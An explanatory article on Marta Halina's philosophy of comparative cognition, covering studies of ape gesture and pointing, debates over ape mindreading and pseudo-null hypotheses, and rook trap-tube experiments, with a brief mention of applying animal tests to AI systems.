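# Marta Halina on methods for studying animal minds, and their use for AI

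## Inferring minds from behaviour, and Halina's studies of ape gesture

Marta Halina is a philosopher of cognitive science at the University of Cambridge who studies how scientists learn about minds that cannot describe themselves. Most of her work concerns comparative psychology (also called comparative cognition), the experimental study of how the minds of different species work and differ. She has run experiments on great apes and written about what such experiments can establish. She has also asked the same questions about research on artificial intelligence (AI).

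The basic difficulty of the field is underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fails to settle which hypothesis to believe. Halina discusses an example in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Methods in Comparative Cognition* (2023). Crows drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. A crow might do this because it has learned that cars break nuts, or because its ancestors evolved a habit of dropping nuts from a height, perhaps long before there were any cars. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour. An experimenter could, for instance, count dropped nuts with and without a car approaching, while controlling for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree. That might rule out one rival explanation, but it will usually leave others.

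### Higher and lower explanations

The most common rival explanation is associative learning, the learning of links between stimuli or between actions and their outcomes. In classical conditioning, a dog that always hears a bell before its food arrives comes to salivate at the bell alone. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an animal's behaviour change what it does later. For example, a cat in a puzzle box tries various actions until one happens to open the door, and over many trials it performs that action sooner. Neither animal needs to understand why the events are connected. Researchers can often construct an associative explanation after the fact for results that first looked like evidence of causal reasoning.

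When both kinds of explanation fit, scientists have traditionally chosen between them using Morgan's Canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. It tells researchers not to explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. The field widely adopted the Canon, but many philosophers now reject it. One complaint is that "higher" has no fixed meaning. Some writers use it to separate concepts from sensations, some to separate conscious thought from reflex, and others to separate everything else from association. Reading the Canon as a preference for simplicity doesn't help much, because an explanation can be simple in several ways, such as positing few entities or requiring few evolutionary changes, and these often favour different explanations. The philosopher Elliott Sober adds that parsimony makes a hypothesis more plausible only under particular background assumptions,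 so it cannot work as a rule for every case.

A better argument for the Canon, which seems closer to Morgan's own, is that higher faculties evolve from lower ones, so they should be rarer in nature, and a scientist should take that into account. Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich point out that Morgan explicitly rejected simplicity as a criterion. The evolutionary argument gives the rule a factual basis, but Irina Mikhalevich argues that if researchers credit association whenever both explanations fit the data, association will look more widespread than it is. Its apparent ubiquity then cannot, on her argument, justify the habit that helped produce it.

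The Canon owes much of its appeal to a fear of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human psychological traits to a nonhuman without sufficient evidence. The fear has some basis. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving geometric shapes, and almost all the viewers described the shapes as doing things like chasing and fighting. People who interpret moving shapes this way may well over-interpret a chimpanzee's behaviour too.

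But observers can also deny an animal a trait that it really has. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss call this error "anthropectomy". It can result from anthropocentrism, which takes the human mind as the standard for describing or ranking other minds. Cameron Buckner describes a related mistake, measuring animals against a flattering picture of human thought. Plenty of human behaviour also comes from quick, unconscious and sometimes irrational processes.

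Halina treats neither error as worse than the other. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she says that whether an animal has insight or episodic memory is an empirical question, just like whether it eats meat. A blanket rule against one error makes the other more likely, so on this view there is no safe default and researchers need better evidence. In her short book *Animal Minds* (2024), she considers the hard case of whether animals reason about things they cannot observe, such as forces and mental states. She finds that current methods have many virtues but often don't provide enough evidence to decide between hypotheses. She recommends looking for more informative patterns in behaviour and drawing much more on neuroscience and biology.

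The University of Cambridge's event notice, *A New ‘Periodic Table’?*, presents work by Halina and colleagues in Australia as a systematic way to think about animal intelligence. They argue that cognition evolved through a series of major transitions, each a qualitative change in how nervous systems processed information. Each transition gave animals new capacities and changed the power and scope of existing ones. For someone worried about anthropocentrism, the scheme is attractive because it groups animals by how their nervous systems work, not by how closely they resemble people. Researchers still have to infer which capacities a given nervous system supports, and behaviour remains a main source of evidence for that.

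Halina took degrees in biology and philosophy at the University of Minnesota in 2006, then spent 2009–2010 as a Fulbright scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig, in the department where the psychologist Michael Tomasello and others studied great apes. In the acknowledgements of her doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Great Ape Social Cognition* (University of California, San Diego, 2013), she writes that in Leipzig she saw how much labour ape research takes and "became concerned with how this work is interpreted". After a postdoctoral fellowship at Washington University in St. Louis, she moved to Cambridge in 2014. The University of Cambridge's profile, *Marta Halina*, lists her as an associate professor, a fellow of Selwyn College and a programme director at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

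Halina co-founded the Kinds of Intelligence programme at the Leverhulme Centre. According to the University of Cambridge notice, the programme aims to develop and critically assess notions of intelligence, using psychology, neurobiology, computer science and philosophy. Including computer science brings machines into a comparison that had mostly concerned animals and people. Halina's contributions include work on a set of tests that gives AI systems tasks from animal experiments.

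### How bonobos ask for a carry

Halina's experimental work began with apes, and it raises the same problem as the crow. Great apes gesture to each other to start grooming, play, sex and travel. Tomasello and his Leipzig colleagues proposed that these gestures come from ontogenetic ritualization, in which two animals shape a gesture through repeated interaction. In *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?*, Perlman (2026) sets out the steps. One ape regularly does something, and another regularly responds. The second ape comes to anticipate the action and starts its response before the first has finished. The first ape then comes to expect this, and performs only the opening part of the action to get the response. In an early description of chimpanzees by Frans Plooij, a mother lifts her infant's arm to groom underneath it. By six and a half months, the infant raises its own arm to make room.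 At eleven months, an infant raises its arm to ask for grooming.

In a 2013 study, Halina, Federico Rossano and Tomasello tried to observe the process as it happened. They focused on a single function, starting a carry, in which a bonobo mother picks up her infant or the infant climbs on so that they can travel together. They observed ten mother–infant pairs at six captive sites, starting when the infants were about ten months old and continuing for six to ten months per pair. They identified 1,173 carries in the recordings and, for each one that an animal initiated, noted who started it and how.

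The team compared repertoires using the Dice coefficient, 2C / (Rx + Ry), where C is the number of initiating behaviours that two animals share and Rx and Ry are the sizes of their repertoires. It runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical repertoires. If one bonobo had four behaviours, another had six, and they shared three, the pair would score 0.6. The team then tested whether animals in the same role (two mothers, or two infants) were more or less similar to each other than a mother and an infant were.

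If gestures arise through ritualization, they should look like fragments of the actions they came from and differ wherever those actions differ. The study found nine types of gesture that roughly fit this prediction. Only infants spun their bodies or stepped with a foot to start a carry, and only mothers presented their backs or bellies. Infants in one group spread their legs, which resembles wrapping them around a mother from above, and infants in that group also got into a carry while hanging from something more often than those in any other group. One infant used a gesture that no other animal used. The researchers calculated that sampling effects alone could not account for the variation, and concluded that ritualization plays an important role in the origin of at least some ape gestures.

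This is good evidence that carrying gestures track carrying habits, but weaker evidence about why, since a gesture can resemble an action without having developed as a shortened form of it. Perlman notes that the findings fit equally well with the idea that the gestures are iconic, meaning that the ape produces a movement because it resembles what the ape wants. The 2013 study excluded that possibility in advance, on the assumption that apes are incapable of it. This looks like the error that Andrews and Huss warn about, though the assumption may still be right. In one experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos gave little sign of using iconic gestures to tell a human how to work a food apparatus, while children of two and a half managed a comparable task. In another, apes failed to learn from iconic gestures that humans made for them. But those tests involved human partners and unfamiliar machines,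 so their results may not apply to gestures between a bonobo and its mother.

The 2013 study did aim to address the rival view of Richard Byrne, Catherine Hobaiter and colleagues at the University of St Andrews, who argue that apes inherit their gestures. Their surveys, which include long-term fieldwork, list 66 gesture types in chimpanzees, 68 in bonobos, 102 in gorillas and 64 in orangutans. All of these species share 36 types, out of more than a thousand that an ape's body could produce. Gestures that at first seemed unique to one animal tended to turn up in others once researchers had watched for long enough. There is also newer evidence that ape gestures overlap with those of young children in Germany and Uganda. Grund, Robbins and Hobaiter (2025) surveyed wild gorillas in *The gestural repertoire of Bwindi mountain gorillas*. However, *Social negotiation and “accents” in Western lowland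 gorillas’ gestural communication* (2024) points out that the earlier surveys reported very few gesture types as species-typical, two of 66 in chimpanzees and eight of about 100 in gorillas.

The best recent evidence for learning comes from a single pair of wild chimpanzees in Uganda. Beryl, the mother, has no left eye. Her daughter Lindsay has a habit of putting a hand over one of Beryl's eyes, usually the good one, when she wants to ride on her mother's back. Van Boekholt, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Idiosyncratic gesture use in a mother-infant dyad in chimpanzees*, analysed 1,203 interactions in twelve mother–infant pairs, filmed over five years. Of the 21 filmed instances between Beryl and Lindsay, 15 came as the two were starting or resuming travel together. When Beryl didn't respond, Lindsay would repeat the gesture or try something else. Three other pairs did something similar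 once each, without the same signs of intent. With five years of footage, it is hard to argue that the finding results from under-sampling, and a purely inherited repertoire would not include a gesture like this. Still, it is only one gesture, and it could have started as a meaningless touch that mother and daughter came to use as a signal, which is a different process from ritualization. Nor does it show that most gestures are learned, since several processes may operate together.

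Rossano, one of Halina's two co-authors in 2013, has since changed his mind. In *The origin of great ape gestural forms*, Graham, Rossano and Moore (2024) reject both the Leipzig and the St Andrews accounts. On their "recruitment view", apes communicate by showing each other familiar bits of behaviour or parts of the body, such as reaching up as if to climb or presenting a shoulder for grooming. Apes have similar bodies and want similar things, so strangers should understand each other without any shared history, and evolution need not have selected the gestures as signals. This would explain the large overlap that St Andrews found and also allow for occasional invented gestures. The view is also clearly testable, because if it is right, a young ape should be able to gesture for something it has never done with another ape, such as sex. Ritualization could not produce such a gesture, because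 there would have been no earlier interactions to shorten.

### What an ape wants when it points

The second experiment concerns the purpose of apes' gestures rather than their origin. Captive apes often point at things for humans. An ape that points at a grape may be trying to make the human look at it, or may be asking for the grape. The human usually looks and then hands over the grape, which satisfies both goals, so the outcome doesn't show which one the ape had.

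In *The goal of ape pointing*, Halina, Liebal and Tomasello (2018) used persistence to distinguish the two possible goals. Apes tend to stop gesturing when they get what they want and to continue when they don't, so a researcher can grant one possible goal, withhold the other and see whether the gesture stops. At the Wolfgang Köhler Primate Research Center in Leipzig, the team pretested 23 apes to find those that reliably pointed in this setting. Twelve apes (nine chimpanzees and three bonobos) went on to the main test. Each ape sat behind a mesh window facing an experimenter. Five grapes hung on the ape's side of a small screen, where the ape could see them but the experimenter could not without leaning forward. Each trial lasted two minutes.

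The experimenter responded differently in each condition when an ape pointed at the grapes. In the motivational condition, which kept the apes interested, the experimenter looked back and forth between the ape and the grapes and handed over a grape. In the successful-look condition, the experimenter looked back and forth in the same way but gave the ape nothing. In the failed-look condition, the experimenter looked at the wrong screen and gave the ape nothing.

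If apes point mainly to direct attention, they should point less once the human has looked at the grapes and keep pointing when the human looks at the wrong place. If they point mainly to request food, they should point as much in one experimental condition as in the other, because they get no grape in either.

Neither prediction came true. The apes pointed for longer when the human had already looked at the grapes. The figures for individual animals average about 23.5 seconds of pointing at the grapes per trial in the successful-look condition and about 15.9 seconds in the failed-look condition (p = 0.016). Nine of the twelve apes showed this difference, and three showed the reverse. The difference was present from the first trial (p = 0.009). The apes also spent more time away from the window in the second failed-look session than in the first, as if they had given up on that experimenter.

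Halina and colleagues suggest that the apes had both goals at once, something like "look at that and give it to me". A human who looks at the grapes has done half of what the ape wants, which gives the ape a reason to keep trying, while a human who stares at the wrong screen seems unlikely to help at all. They proposed this after seeing the results, so the experiment doesn't test it, but it has some independent support. Erica Cartmill and Byrne had found that orangutans repeat a gesture when a human hands over half of the food they asked for, and switch to other gestures when the human hands over the wrong food. The motivational trials also fit the explanation, since in 92% of them the ape did not point again after receiving the last grape.

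The case against the food-request hypothesis depends on measuring persistence by the total time apes spent pointing, rather than by the number of points. Earlier studies had mostly counted gestures. Halina's team sensibly added up the seconds instead, because single points lasted anywhere from under one second to 25 seconds, and because an ape that wanted to adjust its aim had to pull its arm out of one hole in the mesh and put it through another, which would count as a new point. But when the team counted points, they found no difference between the two conditions (p = 0.435), as the food-request hypothesis predicted.

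An associative explanation is also possible. Throughout the pretest and the motivational trials, a human who looked at the grapes then handed one over, so the apes had ample opportunity to learn that a look at the grapes comes before food. An animal that had learned only this link might well point for longer after a successful look, even from the first experimental trial, without having any goal that concerns the human's attention. A control in which looking had never led to food would help to separate the two explanations.

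Even if the dual-goal reading is correct, it leaves open what pointing means to an ape. Pointing could have several specific meanings, or one broad meaning such as "do something about that", with the context supplying the rest. Halina and colleagues propose studying apes in situations without highly desirable food, where they might show a wish only to direct attention. The existing evidence suggests that apes seldom direct attention for its own sake. According to *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022), extensive observation of three human-raised chimpanzees found no case of one pointing at something, or holding it up, merely to share an interest in it, which human infants do from about the age of one.

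The experiment also cannot show why the apes responded to where a person looked. An ape might do so because it understands that the person sees the grapes, or because it has learned what people tend to do next when their heads are at a certain angle. Telling these two explanations apart has turned out to be much harder than telling a request from a call for attention.

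## Ape mindreading and the misuse of null hypotheses

An ape that responds to where a person looks may be mindreading (also called "theory of mind"), which means using information about another agent's mental states to predict or explain that agent's behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees can do this. Thirty years later Josep Call and Tomasello answered that they can, at least for intentions and perceptions. Sceptics led by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli objected that the experiments behind this answer could not support it even in principle. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, defends the experiments. She describes a consensus in favour of animal mindreading, though the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, saw "nothing resembling a consensus" in the same research.

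### How psychologists test for it

Halina takes her definition of mindreading from two of the sceptics, Derek Penn and Povinelli, so her case doesn't rely on a weaker standard than theirs. On this definition, a mindreader has an internal variable, ms, that carries information about another agent's cognitive state, cs, such as a rival's seeing a banana. When cs changes, ms reliably changes with it, so that ms = f(cs). The animal has to work out ms from things it can observe, but it doesn't need to understand that seeing is a mental state or know what a representation is. Halina concentrates on whether apes know which objects another agent can see from its position.

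Psychologists look for ms with two methods that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. The method of difference varies one factor and keeps the rest constant. For example, an experimenter changes whether a person can see the food and checks whether the ape's behaviour changes too. But the experimenter can't stop the person from seeing without also turning their head, closing their eyes or putting up a barrier, and the ape may be responding to that change instead. The method of agreement addresses this problem by keeping the cognitive state the same and varying the other factors. If the ape responds the same way to turned heads, closed eyes and opaque barriers, and these have nothing in common except that the person can't see, then the ape is probably responding to the person's not seeing.

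In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy had chimpanzees beg for food from one of two experimenters, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees mostly ignored the difference, and when they seemed to notice it, they were probably following some visible cue. Most comparative psychologists of the 1990s concluded that chimpanzees don't understand seeing. But chimpanzees seldom have to choose whom to beg from, and Povinelli and Eddy's had needed hundreds of training trials to learn that they had to. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski, Call and Tomasello tested chimpanzees with one experimenter at a time and no training, and found them more sensitive to whether the person could see.

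Experiments on competition changed more researchers' minds. In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food, one in the open and one behind a barrier where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. Later experiments varied what the dominant had seen earlier, or whether food moved after the dominant had looked. In 2006 Alicia Melis and colleagues removed looking behaviour altogether. Chimpanzees stealing food from a competitor preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, so they had to consider what the competitor could see.

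### The logical problem

Let s be the observable situation, cs the mental state the ape attributes to a dominant, and b the behaviour the ape predicts. On the mindreading hypothesis, the ape reasons s → cs → b: the food is in the open, so the dominant sees it, so the dominant will take it. On the behaviour-reading hypothesis, the ape uses only the regularity s → b, that dominants take food that is in the open. The logical problem is that a sceptic can delete the middle step and still explain whatever the ape does. Penn and Povinelli therefore say that researchers must falsify behaviour reading, which they call the "null hypothesis", before they have any evidence of mindreading.

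Halina replies that mindreaders can't observe mental states directly. To pass any of these tests, a mindreader must know that s leads to cs, or it would have no grounds for thinking that the dominant sees the food. It must also know that cs leads to b, or it couldn't predict what the dominant will do. An animal that knows both also knows that s leads to b. So even if a perfect mindreader or an adult human passed the tests, that wouldn't rule out behaviour reading, and no improvement in experimental design could meet the sceptics' demand.

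The philosopher Carl Hempel described the same puzzle about science in 1958, as the "theoretician's dilemma". If a theory's unobservable entities successfully connect some observations to others, a law linking the observations directly could replace them. A physicist could keep the rule that flipping the switch lights the bulb and stop referring to electrons. Hempel answered that being able to drop a theoretical term is no reason to drop it, since the term may help scientists reach their goals. Halina applies this to apes, treating the ape as the theorist. She calls the sceptics' position "second-order behaviorism" because behaviourists wanted scientists to do without unobservable states, and the sceptics, though they accept that apes have memories and abstract rules, insist that apes don't attribute unobservable states to others.

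Any single experiment has some observable feature that goes along with seeing, so Halina looks for evidence by applying the method of agreement to the whole collection of experiments. If apes treat many situations alike, and those situations share no observable cue, then the apes are grouping them by something other than observable cues.

### A cue that the experiments might share

The philosopher Robert Lurz thinks there is a shared cue, which he calls direct line of gaze. An object is in an agent's line of gaze if it is in front of the agent's eyes with no opaque barrier in between. This is a geometric fact, so an ape could learn that dominants go for food in their line of gaze without knowing anything about minds. Halina accepts that a shared cue would undermine the evidence, but says that researchers have controlled for this and that no such cue exists.

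That reply seems too quick. Turned heads, barriers and opaque tunnels look very different, but they all interrupt the line of gaze, and closed eyelids arguably do too. Line of gaze is admittedly an odd sort of "observable", since an ape would have to extract it from many dissimilar scenes. But having a line of gaze to something is different from seeing it, since people can fail to see specks of dust and clean glass doors in their line of gaze.

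Halina tried another defence in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, a paper for a 2015 online symposium. She argues that data can fit a hypothesis without being good evidence for it. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that the runner didn't lose five kilograms, but useless as evidence that the runner lost less than half a kilogram. Following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, Halina says that evidence must come from a "severe" test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. The mindreading hypothesis risked failing because it predicted results in advance. Behaviour reading didn't, because its supporters wrote the rules after seeing the results and also counted failed mindreading experiments in its favour.

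Lurz answered that Hare's experiment tested both hypotheses. If the subordinates had shown no preference for the hidden food, that would have counted against the hypothesis that they track the dominant's line of gaze as well as the hypothesis that they track what it sees. Experiments had refuted several behaviour-reading hypotheses, including the idea that the dominant's behaviour simply intimidated the subordinate. Halina granted that a negative result would count against both hypotheses, but doubted that anyone would have predicted these results from line of gaze without first thinking about seeing.

 

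Lurz wins this exchange by Halina's own standard. She had asked that any rival explanation have some independent support before experimenters take it seriously, and the line-of-gaze explanation does. Other studies show that chimpanzees follow the gaze of humans and other chimpanzees, and use it to find hidden food. Her 2015 argument does refute the claim that these experiments can't provide evidence even in principle, but it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether apes track seeing or line of gaze.

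At the symposium, the philosopher Kristin Andrews argued that a test is severe only if it rarely gives false positives, and that nobody knows how often an ape that merely reads behaviour would pass. Halina replied that no experiment is infallible and that researchers work to reduce such errors. She also mentions in a note that journals' reluctance to publish negative results could distort the record. This matters because her argument relies on how often the mindreading hypothesis has survived testing.

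### Memory, goggles and fake bananas

Heyes also dislikes the behaviour-reading hypothesis, because its rules come from common sense and have little evidence. She prefers "submentalising", in which general processes such as attention and memory produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. In humans, for example, people are slower to count the dots in a picture of a room when a cartoon figure faces only some of them, as if they couldn't help registering what the figure sees. But an arrow in place of the figure slows them just as much.

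Heyes applies the idea to Thomas Bugnyar's 2011 experiment on ravens, which she considers the best work on animal mindreading since 1990. When choosing which food store to visit first, the ravens took account of which competitor had been visible while the experimenter buried the food, but not if a curtain had blocked the competitor's view. Heyes suggests that the curtain may have disrupted the ravens' memory, since the competitor later appeared without it. She proposes a control in which the curtain is present but doesn't block the view. Halina thinks submentalising improves on behaviour reading, but objects that Heyes cites no studies showing that barriers affect ravens' memories in this way. Her objection seems fair, though the control still sounds worth running.

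Heyes also has more practical criticisms. Povinelli's group had trouble replicating the competition results. Also, a dominant ape that knows where the food is will probably head for it faster, which could deter the subordinate without any mindreading. Halina considers such early objections plausible but says better designs have since weakened them.

Heyes recommends a "goggles" test to distinguish seeing from its visible signs. An animal learns from its own experience that it can see through a screen with a red border but not through one with a blue border. The screens otherwise look the same from a distance. The animal then watches a competitor behind one of them. If it expects the competitor to see through only the red one, it must have drawn on its own experience of seeing. Halina points out that a sceptic can still posit a rule linking the border's colour to the competitor's behaviour.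 But the animal would have had no chance to learn that rule by watching others, which makes the sceptic's explanation much less plausible.

Lurz proposed a more elaborate test with fake bananas. Chimpanzees first learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake. Only the subordinate then learns that a red transparent barrier makes yellow things look orange. If it takes a yellow banana from behind the red barrier, it presumably expects the dominant to see a fake. But Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* gives a behaviour-reading explanation even for this choice. The subordinate might group "yellow behind red" with "orange in the open" because both seem to offer the same opportunities for action.

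Buckner concludes that the two sides really disagree about what it takes to represent something. People recognise cows by their looks, moos and smell, and a horse in a good enough cow costume would fool them, but nobody infers that they lack the concept of a cow. On several theories of representation, a state that responds only to line of gaze could still represent seeing, if the state is useful because it detects seeing. Buckner suggests testing whether animals can learn new cues to what others see and combine them with old ones. Halina's papers cite Buckner's article once among arguments against the sceptics and once among the sceptics' own work. This is understandable, because Buckner criticises both sides for not stating their theory of representation.

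In his lecture notes *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, Stephen Butterfill agrees with Halina that the logical problem is a general sceptical problem, but denies that her conclusion follows. An animal might track mental states in a wide variety of circumstances without representing them. On the definition that Halina borrowed from the sceptics, an internal variable that tracks seeing reliably enough counts as mindreading. So her argument works against Penn and Povinelli, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether apes think of others as having minds.

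Newer experiments have tested apes in a wider range of situations. Butterfill's list includes findings that apes take account of what others can see in mirrors or through screens, and that their gaze anticipates what someone with a false belief will do. In 2025 Townrow and Krupenye reported that bonobos point to hidden food more often for a person who doesn't know where it is than for one who does. The task is cooperative, so fear of a dominant animal can't explain the result. But Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the task was too familiar. In earlier trials, a person who had watched the hiding handed over the food whether or not the ape pointed. An ape could have learned that pointing is unnecessary in that situation without any idea of what the person knew. Another 2025 study, *Mental representation of the locations and identities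 of multiple hidden agents*, tested whether a bonobo named Kanzi could represent where hidden people were and who they were. It didn't test whether he could represent what they knew.

### What a null hypothesis is for

Penn and Povinelli call behaviour reading the "null hypothesis", which gives it a large advantage. On this approach, researchers must reject behaviour reading before accepting mindreading, and should accept behaviour reading if they can't reject it. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, call this a "pseudo-null", meaning a substantive hypothesis about causes that is treated like a statistical null without the statistical setting that would justify this.

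In the two-tunnel experiment, even if the apes didn't care which tunnel was transparent, their results for the two would differ a little because of things like the order of trials and where the food was. Researchers hold these nuisance variables constant or randomise them, and estimate the remaining noise from how much results vary within each condition. The null hypothesis is that this noise alone accounts for the difference between conditions.

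Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of rejecting a true null, and often a 20% risk of keeping a false one. The second figure corresponds to 80% power, the probability of detecting an effect that is really there. Imagine 200 experiments, half of which study a real effect:

| | Null rejected | Null kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 experiments with a real effect | 80 | 20 |
| 100 experiments with no effect | 5 | 95 |

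Researchers are right in 80 of the 85 experiments where they reject the null (about 94%) and in 95 of the 115 where they keep it (about 83%). If power falls to 30%, they keep the null in 165 experiments and are right in only 95 of them (about 58%). Power in the behavioural sciences is notoriously low, so keeping the null often means little more than that researchers didn't detect an effect.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that this asymmetry comes from Occam's razor, which gives the simpler hypothesis the benefit of the doubt. Bausman and Halina disagree. They say that researchers favour the null because it describes noise that has already been measured, and researchers want to know whether anything else is going on.

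Unlike a statistical null hypothesis, behaviour reading is a claim about how apes think. Sceptics usually bring it in after the statistics are finished, to explain a difference that noise can't account for. It also makes no prediction about how the data will be distributed, so it has no equivalent of the 5% or the 80%. If behaviour reading and mindreading both predict that apes will prefer the opaque tunnel, researchers can't use that result to reject either in favour of the other.

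Bausman and Halina find the same strategy in ecology. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory uses random changes in population size, immigration and the formation of new species to explain how common different species are. It assumes that individuals of every species have the same chances of reproducing and dying, so it leaves out selection, the effect of differences between species. Hubbell argued that when the neutral theory fits the data, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who wants a more complex explanation. But Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala built a model with strong selection that was mathematically equivalent to a neutral one, so a good fit couldn't show which process was operating.

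### Simplicity and the case for a default

A defender of pseudo-nulls might appeal to model selection, which gives simplicity a precise role. The Akaike information criterion scores a statistical model as 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the model's maximum likelihood given the data. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

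Bausman and Halina give three replies. First, the criterion picks the best of the available models, which may all be bad. Second, it counts parameters, and a hypothesis that leaves out a cause doesn't necessarily have fewer of them. The neutral model has three, while an older selection model, the "broken stick", has two. Third, it doesn't show which mechanism produced the data, which is the point in dispute for both apes and species.

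Model selection may even favour mindreading if one applies it to the models that apes themselves use. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) describes Clatterbuck's proposal that chimpanzees' own models of behaviour can be more or less parsimonious, and that mindreading models have an adaptive advantage. Andrew Whiten's picture of mindreading helps show how this could work. If an ape links each of ten kinds of situation directly to each of ten responses, it needs 100 links. If it routes them all through one intermediate state, such as "the rival knows where the food is", it needs only 20. This makes it hard to say which hypothesis is simpler, but it doesn't establish that apes use such a state. Heyes points out that ordinary associative learning can also carry a response over to a new situation.

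Bausman and Halina agree with Sober that researchers should argue for a simpler hypothesis from any background facts that favour it, rather than from Occam's razor itself. They want researchers to treat behaviour reading and mindreading equally, comparing them on evidence, generality, coherence with other theories and simplicity. They leave open that behaviour reading might be the better hypothesis.

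Irina Mikhalevich noted at the symposium that sceptics see behaviour reading as the default, and so feel no need to show that it has passed severe tests. This view has some merit. Andrews argues that every mindreader must also read behaviour, which makes mindreading an addition to something already there, much as an experimental effect is an addition to noise. Halina's own 2015 argument, that anyone who knows s → cs → b also knows s → b, seems to support the same view. Bausman and Halina answer that the behaviour-reading hypothesis also claims that apes have exactly the rules they need for each task and manage without representing mental states. A mindreader can derive s → b from what it knows about seeing, but a behaviour reader must learn or inherit each rule some other way, and it is disputed whether apes have done so.

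Researchers could also justify a default by the harm each kind of error would do. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed this kind of testing, compared choosing which error to avoid with deciding how many judges it should take to convict a prisoner. If wrongly crediting apes with mindreading would do more harm than wrongly denying it, researchers could reasonably demand stronger evidence before crediting them. They would have to argue that it does more harm, and people who care about how apes are treated might well argue the opposite. Even then, the default would justify only withholding judgement. Penn and Povinelli went further and concluded that chimpanzees reason only about what they can observe, and that conclusion would need its own evidence.

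## Designing tests of reasoning for animals and AI

Psychologists who study how animals solve physical problems also have a default explanation, associative learning, which they usually try to rule out before crediting an animal with causal reasoning. Halina examines this habit in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022), which extends her case against pseudo-null hypotheses. She uses "causal reasoning" to mean making inferences about the world, and intervening in it, based on its causal structure, such as the fact that heavy things fall when unsupported. An animal that can do this should recognise a familiar problem even when the problem looks quite different.

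### Four tubes and eight rooks

Her main example is an experiment on rooks, birds of the crow family, that Amanda Seed and colleagues published in 2006. The birds had to get food out of transparent "trap tubes" without letting it fall into a trap. The first two tubes each had a working trap and a similar-looking but harmless decoy.

In Tube A, the food slid over the top of the decoy. In Tube B, the decoy was a hole with no bottom, so the food fell through and the bird could still get it. Four rooks started with Tube A and four with Tube B. Seven of the eight learned to solve their first tube, and all seven then solved the other. So they weren't relying on a cue that only one tube had, such as the bottomless hole. But in both tubes the working trap had a black disc at the bottom, and a bird could have solved both just by avoiding the disc.

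Tubes C and D removed that cue. Neither had a trap with a disc at the bottom, and the old decoys now worked as traps. The two tubes also shared no useful cue, since moving the food away from a black circle would work in Tube C but fail in Tube D. Each of the seven birds had 20 trials with each tube, and only one, Guillem, solved both. Seed and colleagues tentatively suggested that Guillem might have understood the unobservable causal features of the task, and that the other six probably hadn't.

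Guillem's success was probably not luck. If a guessing bird had a 5% chance of passing each tube, it would pass both about once in 400 attempts, and the chance that at least one of seven guessing birds would do so is under 2%. But one success among seven birds is weak evidence of how common the ability is, since the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% of rooks to about 58%. The result also doesn't show how Guillem passed, because a bird might learn a separate rule for each tube during its 20 trials.

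### How association could solve every tube

Halina argues that even solving all four tubes doesn't rule out unlimited associative learning (UAL), a powerful form of associative learning that Simona Ginsburg, Eva Jablonka and others have described. An animal with UAL can learn about new combinations of stimuli, link events that are separated in time, and build new associations on old ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that almost all vertebrates have it, along with some arthropods, such as honeybees, and some molluscs, such as octopuses.

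An animal that can associate almost anything with almost anything else needs some way to pick out the associations that matter. On Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, it has an internal model that predicts what it will sense next, and it learns when a prediction turns out wrong. It ignores most of what it already expected, and it gives less weight to errors from unreliable signals. A toy version of the idea is:

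new prediction = old prediction + w × (outcome − old prediction)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for more reliable signals. Suppose a young rook starts out expecting an unsupported object to fall half the time (0.5), w is 0.2, and the object falls every time (an outcome of 1). The rook's prediction rises to 0.6, then 0.68, and is about 0.95 after ten falls. The colour of a barrier has no steady connection with whether food gets past it, so the rook's predictions from colour are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and never settle on a useful value.

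Crows and their relatives spend much of their early life handling objects, so a rook has many chances to learn that surfaces hold things up and that solid walls stop them. It should learn this more easily than a rule about black discs. Because these models represent regularities at several levels of abstraction, the rook could apply what it has learned to a tube that looks unfamiliar.

Halina admits that this account makes the other six birds' failures more puzzling than Guillem's success, since all the birds had long experience of solid objects. Seed's team had suggested that the task may be too unlike anything rooks meet in nature.

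One objection to that answer is that UAL is too flexible to predict much. It can explain a bird's success by its experience and a failure by the artificiality of the task. Even newly hatched chicks, which have had little time to learn, seem to grasp that one solid object can't pass through another, but UAL can accommodate this because its models also draw on an animal's evolutionary history. UAL does make one prediction that could fail, however: rooks should learn causal regularities more readily than arbitrary cues, provided that they have met those regularities before. An experimenter could test this by comparing birds that grew up with different kinds of objects.

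It is also unclear whether UAL is a rival to causal reasoning. Researchers already use the same sort of predictive model to explain how people and animals learn about causes, which Halina acknowledges but sets aside. If a bird has an abstract model of support and solidity and uses it to decide which way to move the food, it is hard to say what else causal reasoning would require.

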